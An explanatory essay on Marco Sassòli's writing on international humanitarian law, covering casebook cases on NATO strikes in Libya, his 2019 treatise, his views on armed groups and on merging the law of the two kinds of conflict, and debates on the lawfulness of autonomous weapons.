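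Hansen starts with the classification of the conflict. Foreign states were attacking Libyan government forces, which normally makes a conflict international, and Amnesty treated it that way. But the rebels' National Transitional Council had asked for the intervention. A lawyer who regards the council as Libya's government by then, as France already did, can argue that the foreign states were helping a government against an armed group, which would make the conflict non-international. NATO itself is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, and its members are not all bound by the same treaties. The United States, for example, has never joined Additional Protocol I. Hansen therefore asks whether the alliance is bound only by customary law, the subject of Sassòli's doctoral thesis. The classification matters less for the bombing than it might, because Amnesty relied only on rules that it considered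 customary in every type of conflict.

NATO told the commission that it struck only when it had "zero expectation" of killing or injuring civilians. Hansen asks whether air strikes are lawful only on that condition. It is settled that they are not. A strike that kills civilians can still comply with the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality. NATO's own standard was stricter than the law's, so a failure to meet it doesn't prove a violation.

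The strike on Zlitan on 4 August is a harder case. Officers had been meeting in a house about 50 metres from the home of Mustafa Naji al-Morabit, whose family feared an attack and slept elsewhere. By 2 August the officers had fled, leaving the front gate wide open, and the family returned home. They had slept there for two nights when a bomb hit their house at about 6:30 a.m., killing al-Morabit's wife and two of their three children. NATO said it had identified the site as a senior commander's "command and control node". The commission thought NATO had probably hit the wrong building.

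Hansen asks whether the officers' house was a lawful target on 1, 2 and 4 August. A building becomes a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it also offers a definite military advantage at the time. On 1 August the officers' use of the house was probably enough. Once they had gone, an attacker would have to rely on "purpose", meaning the use the enemy intended to make of the house. The open gate suggests that the officers didn't intend to return.

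She then asks whether the law prohibits a mistake. On the usual reading, a crew who believe they are bombing a command post are not directing an attack at civilians. The case then depends on Article 57 of the Protocol, which requires an attacker to do everything "feasible" to verify the target. If that means checking the information planners already have, NATO may have made a tragic but lawful error. If it also means gathering more information when there is time, NATO probably broke the rule, although a careless mistake would not normally make anyone a war criminal. The allies had controlled the sky since March, and nothing in the extracts suggests that this strike was urgent. Two days of watching might have shown that the officers had left and that a family was living next door.

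The disagreement over the strike at Sirte on 25 September is about proportionality. The strike, at about four in the morning, killed four children and three women in the home of Salem Diyab. His relative Mosbah Ahmed Diyab, a brigadier-general in Gaddafi's forces, lived elsewhere but had visited that evening and may still have been there. Amnesty argued that the presence of at least seven civilians was reason enough to cancel or delay the attack. Hansen asks students whether they agree, and whether NATO had to be completely certain that the general was inside.

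An enemy general is a lawful target even when asleep, and the law doesn't demand complete certainty. It also sets no number of civilian deaths above which an attack becomes disproportionate, although Amnesty comes close to setting one. Much depends on what counts as the "concrete and direct military advantage". If it is only what the general's death that night would have changed, seven civilian deaths look excessive. France and Britain declared when they joined the Protocol that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. A lawyer who follows them could give more weight to the general's role in the defence of Sirte, but the extracts don't describe his role. NATO could hardly claim that it was unaware of the civilians, since it should have expected a family to be in a family home before dawn. Amnesty's argument about delay is stronger than its argument about the number of deaths, because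 the general was a visitor and NATO could perhaps have waited for him to leave.

Hansen also asks how anyone could find evidence, eight months after an attack, that a house had been a military objective. Soldiers leave, radios are removed, and neighbours may have reasons not to mention them. The lack of traces is therefore inconclusive evidence against NATO, and NATO gave the commission too little information to settle whether the sites had been military objectives.

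### Whose opinions, and how readers have received the book

The ICRC publishes the casebook, hosts its cases online, and gives technical and promotional support. Its *Disclaimer* says that the views in the cases and documents are neither the ICRC's nor those of Sassòli and his co-authors. Amnesty's view of the Sirte strike is therefore Amnesty's alone. Some of the selected decisions clearly violate IHL, and some of the facts may be unproven. Sassòli and his co-authors did write the outline of the law, however, and took responsibility for its mistakes.

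Natalie Wagner, then a law clerk at the International Criminal Court, linked the missing answers to the ICRC's principle of neutrality in her review of the French edition (Wagner (2003), in *Marco Sassòli & Antoine A. Bouvier, Un droit dans la guerre ?*). Her explanation is compatible with Sassòli's, but it also covers the questions that do have a right answer. Despite the neutral presentation, Sassòli and Bouvier admit that their selection came nowhere near a fair geographic spread, because some wars produce far more judgments, UN reports and press articles than others that may have more victims.

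The ICRC counted 274,093 unique visitors to the platform in 2016, 16% more than the year before, and 702,066 users in 2023. The two counts may not use the same method, and neither distinguishes professors who build courses on the casebook from casual visitors. Still, the audience has clearly grown, and it extends beyond the university teachers the authors wrote for. Quintin said in the ICRC interview that surveys had found students, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers among the users.

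Wagner called the French edition "an indispensable reference tool", but most of her review is description, and she thanked Sandoz, who wrote the casebook's preface, for comments on her draft. Other assessments also come from people close to the Red Cross. Theodor Meron (2000) reviewed the first edition in the ICRC's own journal, and another reviewer, Timothy McCormack (2002), held a chair at Melbourne named after the Australian Red Cross. To promote the online version, the ICRC quoted Professor Julia Grignon, who called it "a fantastic teaching and research tool" (ICRC's *How Does Law Protect in War?*) and later became its fourth author.

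## The treatise of 2019 and his article on autonomous weapons

In his 2019 treatise, *International Humanitarian Law: Rules, Controversies, and Solutions to Problems Arising in Warfare*, Sassòli takes positions of his own, whereas he and his co-authors left the questions in their casebook unanswered. The first edition had 656 pages. The second, published online on 8 February 2024, has 796.

### What the treatise covers

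Both editions have eleven chapters. The longest, about 200 pages in the second edition, covers what Sassòli calls the protective regimes, such as the rules on prisoners of war, civilians and occupied territory. About 70 pages deal with how IHL relates to other branches of law, including human rights law. About 175 pages cover "cross-cutting issues", among them terrorism, cyber warfare, gender and autonomous weapons.

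The order of the chapters is unusual. Sassòli spends more than 110 pages on how to get the parties to respect IHL before he explains when it applies. The casebook's teaching notes recommend a similar order.

In the 2019 treatise, Sassòli chose to discuss controversies that matter in practice rather than cover every rule. Readers can find every rule in the article-by-article commentaries on the Geneva Conventions. He sat on the editorial committee for the ICRC's new commentaries and co-edited a separate one of 1,651 pages, published in Oxford in 2015. The drawback of a selective book by one author is that a hurried reader may mistake his solution to a disputed question for settled law.

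In the second edition, he took account of the war between Russia and Ukraine and asked what remains of the law of neutrality, which covers states that stay out of a war. He added sections on sieges and humanitarian corridors, people with disabilities, the media, outer space, and human control over autonomous weapons.

Reviews of the treatise have been favourable. In the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*, Maxime Nijs (2024) praises the second edition for its rigour and its "pragmatic yet principled solutions". Nijs considers it timely because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have exposed deep disagreements about what the law means, including worries that some belligerents interpret it ever more permissively. At least four journals reviewed the first edition. In the *Polish Yearbook of International Law*, Patrycja Grzebyk wrote: "A giant, on whose arms other IHL researchers can grow, has spoken."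 The publisher chose that line for its website, along with similar praise from the other three reviews, so these excerpts are poor evidence of what the reviewers disliked. One of the four reviews appeared in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, and Sassòli had been on that journal's editorial board. Sharper criticism comes from lawyers who disagree with him on particular questions.

### The Mariupol remark

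In 2022 Sassòli said on Swiss radio that as long as Ukrainian forces defended every house in Mariupol, Russian forces could attack every house there. Social media users objected, and he didn't reply. He later told Völkerrechtsblog that they were right under jus ad bellum, but that he had been talking only about IHL. He also said he had no time to explain the law on social media, where no journalist mediates and too many people write in bad faith.

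But he now says that Russian forces "do not violate IHL" by such attacks, rather than that they "may attack", within the usual limits where civilians remain. "May attack" sounds like a permission, which Russia did not have. The new wording leaves open that the attack may be unlawful for another reason. Whether such an attack violates IHL also depends on the facts, since a house that nobody is defending or otherwise using for the war remains protected.

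The critics could still ask why the law should treat an aggressor's soldiers like anyone else's. The usual answer is practical, since nearly every government claims to be defending itself. If aggressors had fewer rights under IHL, each side would apply the worse rules to the other. Soldiers would also have less reason to spare anyone if every shot they fired were already a crime. Responsibility for starting the war then falls on the state and its leaders. Sassòli's distinction answers the critics on the law, but in 2022 it was little comfort to Ukrainians, because no international court could try Russia's leaders for aggression.

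In the second edition he defends the strict separation of the two bodies of law, but accepts that it needs some nuance at sea. This is probably because the law of naval warfare lets a belligerent stop or blockade neutral ships, and it is hard to see why an aggressor should gain such rights over them.

The Mariupol remark is typical of his method. In the same interview he called himself one of the "dinosaurs" who still distinguish law from justice, and "a rather practical author" who looks for pragmatic solutions while respecting the ideal of the rule of law. He agreed that he prefers such solutions because people are more likely to follow them. In a 2015 chapter, Sassòli and Issar described the existing rules as "largely adequate" and the lack of mechanisms to enforce them as the main problem. If that is right, a lawyer can do more good by making the present rules work than by asking states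 for better ones.

A risk of this kind of pragmatism is that the interpretation belligerents will most readily follow may be the one that requires least of them, which is close to the worry Nijs reports. Sassòli is most willing to ask less of belligerents when they are armed groups.

### Rules that armed groups can keep

In *Taking Armed Groups Seriously* (2010), Sassòli argued that states and lawyers often develop and interpret IHL without considering the realities of the armed groups it binds. He proposed letting these groups formally accept the law, so that they would feel it was partly theirs, and rewarding them for respecting it. They would report on their own compliance to an existing or new institution and could face sanctions for violations. The article appeared while he chaired Geneva Call, whose deeds of commitment put part of these proposals into practice.

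He gave detailed examples ten years later in *International Humanitarian Law Applicable to Non-International Armed Conflicts*. The ICRC holds that customary law forbids arbitrary detention in any armed conflict, and that this requires a legal basis laid down in advance and a chance for detainees to challenge their detention. An armed group would therefore have to legislate and set up hearings before it could hold any captured soldier. It could also comply by detaining nobody, but Sassòli thinks it would then probably execute soldiers who surrender.

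Command responsibility creates a similar problem. A commander who fails to punish subordinates for war crimes can be guilty himself, yet a rebel commander may have no legal power to put anyone on trial. Other rules are stricter for armed groups than for states. Under a treaty of 2000, states may accept volunteers as young as 16, while armed groups may recruit nobody under 18. Pillage means taking property without the owner's consent, and in most countries the state legally owns natural resources, so a government that mines them can't be guilty of pillage. An armed group that mines them in territory it controls commits a war crime, even if it spends the proceeds on the local population.

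Sassòli would test every rule by asking whether an armed group that wants to obey it can do so without necessarily losing the war. He suggests a "sliding scale" on which better organised groups with firmer control of territory have more obligations. Both sides in the Spanish Civil War, for example, governed territory and fought mainly with regular armies, so they could have respected nearly all the rules for wars between states, which a group in hiding could not do. The scale would apply to categories of groups, and every group would have to meet a humanitarian minimum. Otherwise a weak group could claim that attacking civilians was its only realistic way of fighting.

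The difficulty is deciding which rules the government must then follow. If both sides must follow the same rules, the government has fewer duties under IHL when its enemy is weaker. Sassòli admits this may look absurd, although human rights law would still bind the government. If the government must follow all the rules and the armed group only some, the two sides are no longer equal before IHL.

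In a debate in the June 2011 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Sassòli argued for the sliding scale and Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, argued against it. The journal had asked them for radically opposed positions and warned readers that their real views were more nuanced.

The best case for equality starts with the victims, since a prisoner needs food, safety and a fair hearing just as much when the captors are weak. Soldiers may also see less reason for restraint if the law openly requires less of the enemy. And if a group's obligations grew as it became better organised, it would have a reason to plead weakness. In 2020 Sassòli accepted much of this. He still thought equality might be a fiction in civil wars, and doubted that American soldiers in Afghanistan had ever expected the Taliban to follow the same rules. But he feared that abandoning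 equality would make government soldiers less willing to comply and start "a race to the bottom".

He also pointed out that most suffering in these wars comes from rape, torture and the killing of helpless people, which any fighter can refrain from. The sliding scale would therefore change only a small part of the law, and perhaps less. Many duties, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, already apply only as far as a party can carry them out. Lawyers could read the rules on detention the same way, which would leave equality formally intact. The argument for realism seems stronger than the argument for giving up equality.

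Similarly, under the threshold set out in the treatise, a group must have a certain degree of organisation before it counts as a party to a conflict, so IHL does not give the least organised groups duties they could never perform. In a 2022 article, *How will international humanitarian law develop in the future*, Sassòli went further and imagined states agreeing on core obligations, with each state and each armed group then working out the details for itself.

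### The "dark side" of merging the two bodies of law

Many of the rules that Sassòli considers unrealistic for armed groups come from the law of wars between states. Treaties contain few rules for civil wars, and courts and scholars have filled the gaps by analogy or by finding customary rules that apply to both kinds of war. The turning point was the *Tadić* decision of 1995, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that many of the same rules apply in both. Ten years later, the ICRC's study of customary law listed at least 136 of its 161 rules as applying to both.

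Sassòli subtitled a 2015 essay on this convergence "Dark Side of a Good Idea". In the 2020 article, he explained the good side, which is that victims face similar problems in both kinds of war and need the same protection. Aid workers would also no longer have to classify a conflict before invoking the rules. In a war of secession, classifying the conflict can mean taking sides, as he had seen in Croatia in 1991.

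Applying the law of wars between states to civil wars has a drawback, because that law grants powers to kill and detain as well as protections. In wars between states, captured soldiers get prisoner-of-war status in return, but no government offers this to its own rebels. According to Sassòli, it is now states and their armies that want to bring the rules of international conflicts into civil wars, selectively and mainly for the powers. This can also displace human rights law, which often protects a rebel better. He had objected to the same selectiveness in the American "war on terror".

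If IHL authorises a state to intern rebels, and the two sides are equal, it also authorises the rebels to intern soldiers, a consequence that governments claiming these powers may not want. Sassòli cites a 2014 British High Court judgment on this point, in a case brought by Serdar Mohammed, an Afghan whom British forces had detained.

He is also wary of the ICRC's count. The study drew only on the official practice of states, and states mostly train and write their manuals for wars against other states. Unsurprisingly, they then handle civil wars the same way. Yet in 1977 they refused to write the same rules into Additional Protocol II, the treaty on non-international conflicts.

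The judges in *Tadić* put the opposing case well. What is inhumane in wars between states, they wrote, "cannot but be inhumane and inadmissible in civil strife". Theodor Meron, the former tribunal president, agrees. In the interview *How international humanitarian law develops*, he calls the blurring of the two kinds of conflict the "critical trigger" for making IHL more humane. This is hard to dispute for bombing hospitals or torturing prisoners, and Sassòli doesn't try. But the judges' reasoning supports extending prohibitions to civil wars, not extending a power to kill or detain. Sassòli's warning is soundest about such powers, and weaker as an objection to convergence in general.

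In the treatise, Sassòli keeps international and non-international armed conflicts separate and discusses the uses and limits of analogies between them. He expects the distinction to disappear only in a world state, even though humanitarians want it gone and it makes the law harder to teach.

### Autonomous weapons

Sassòli's 33-page article *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) appeared in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies* while campaigners were calling for a preventive ban. He wrote that his "first feeling is not skepticism, but hope for better respect of IHL". He attributed this hope to the wars he had seen, where the many violations were all committed by people, though he acknowledged that no robots had been there.

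Sassòli argued that a robot cannot hate, fear or tire. It has no instinct to survive, so it can hold its fire until it has established that the target is legitimate. It can also take in more information than a soldier and process it faster. He thought it more reasonable to expect compliance with humanitarian law from someone who builds a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on a battlefield.

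These advantages depend on the machine being technically able to perceive the information that IHL makes relevant and apply the law to it, and on its never doing what its makers did not want it to do. At an ICRC meeting that March, reported in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), Sassòli added that people must always be able to predict what the machine will do. For the time being, he would have limited such weapons to intense fighting against declared enemy forces, in situations that need no proportionality assessment. Even there, the machine would have to recognise surrender.

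Sassòli rejected the view, held by many lawyers, that proportionality requires a value judgement no machine can make. He saw targeting decisions as objective assessments of fact, and told the meeting that an agreed formula would help human soldiers too. He thought the harder problem was military advantage, which changes with the commander's plans and the course of the battle. People would have to keep updating the machine, and he considered this the most serious legal argument against leaving one fully autonomous for long.

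Sassòli argued that responsibility stays with human beings, because IHL addresses only them. Those who plan an attack may be far away and act long beforehand, provided they set the machine's parameters and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them. He wrote that the accountability of producers and programmers still needed clarifying.

The condition about prediction may be the hardest to meet. A technical speaker at the same meeting explained that the better-performing classification and decision software was often unpredictable, while all safety-critical aircraft software then in use was fully predictable. Machine perception is far better today than in 2014, but it is still hard to predict what a system that learns will do in a new situation.

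Sassòli's view of proportionality is also still disputed. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) holds that such judgements depend on values and on how the particular situation is interpreted, not on numbers. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that armies' use of AI is already making parts of targeting law more objective. This is roughly what Sassòli hoped for, though a formula can be wrong even if an army adopts it.

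Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) is more pessimistic about accountability than Sassòli was. Commanders are liable for crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, and programmers may not foresee what a machine will do, so most of them would escape criminal liability. States remain responsible for wrongful acts involving AI, as Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) points out, but this responsibility is not criminal.

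The article *Programmed to Obey* (2025) offers a stronger reply, because it grants for the sake of argument Sassòli's main hope that machines will follow the rules better than people. It argues that they would still lack the human capacity to do more than the law demands. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy washing in a river, but sometimes lets him live. A machine that fires whenever its parameters are met removes that possibility.

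Sassòli could reply that the same freedom allows soldiers to commit atrocities, and that programmers can build in restraint, though such restraint would work only in situations the programmers foresaw. But the objection is mainly moral. IHL does not require mercy of this kind, so someone who separates law from justice as firmly as Sassòli does could accept the objection and still consider the weapons lawful.

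Much of the later debate has moved from defining autonomy to asking how much control people must keep. Amoroso (2017), in *Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy*, welcomed this change because the broad American definition of autonomy covers some weapons already in use, such as Israel's Harpy. Sassòli had written about more adaptable systems that did not yet exist. He discussed "meaningful human control" in a new section of the treatise's second edition. At an ICRC meeting in 2014, he had required people to set the parameters in advance, while Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, wanted meaningful control over each attack. States have discussed these weapons for about a decade in an expert group under the UN's conventional weapons convention and, as Amoroso notes, more recently in the General Assembly, but as of late 2026 no treaty specifically on them is in force.
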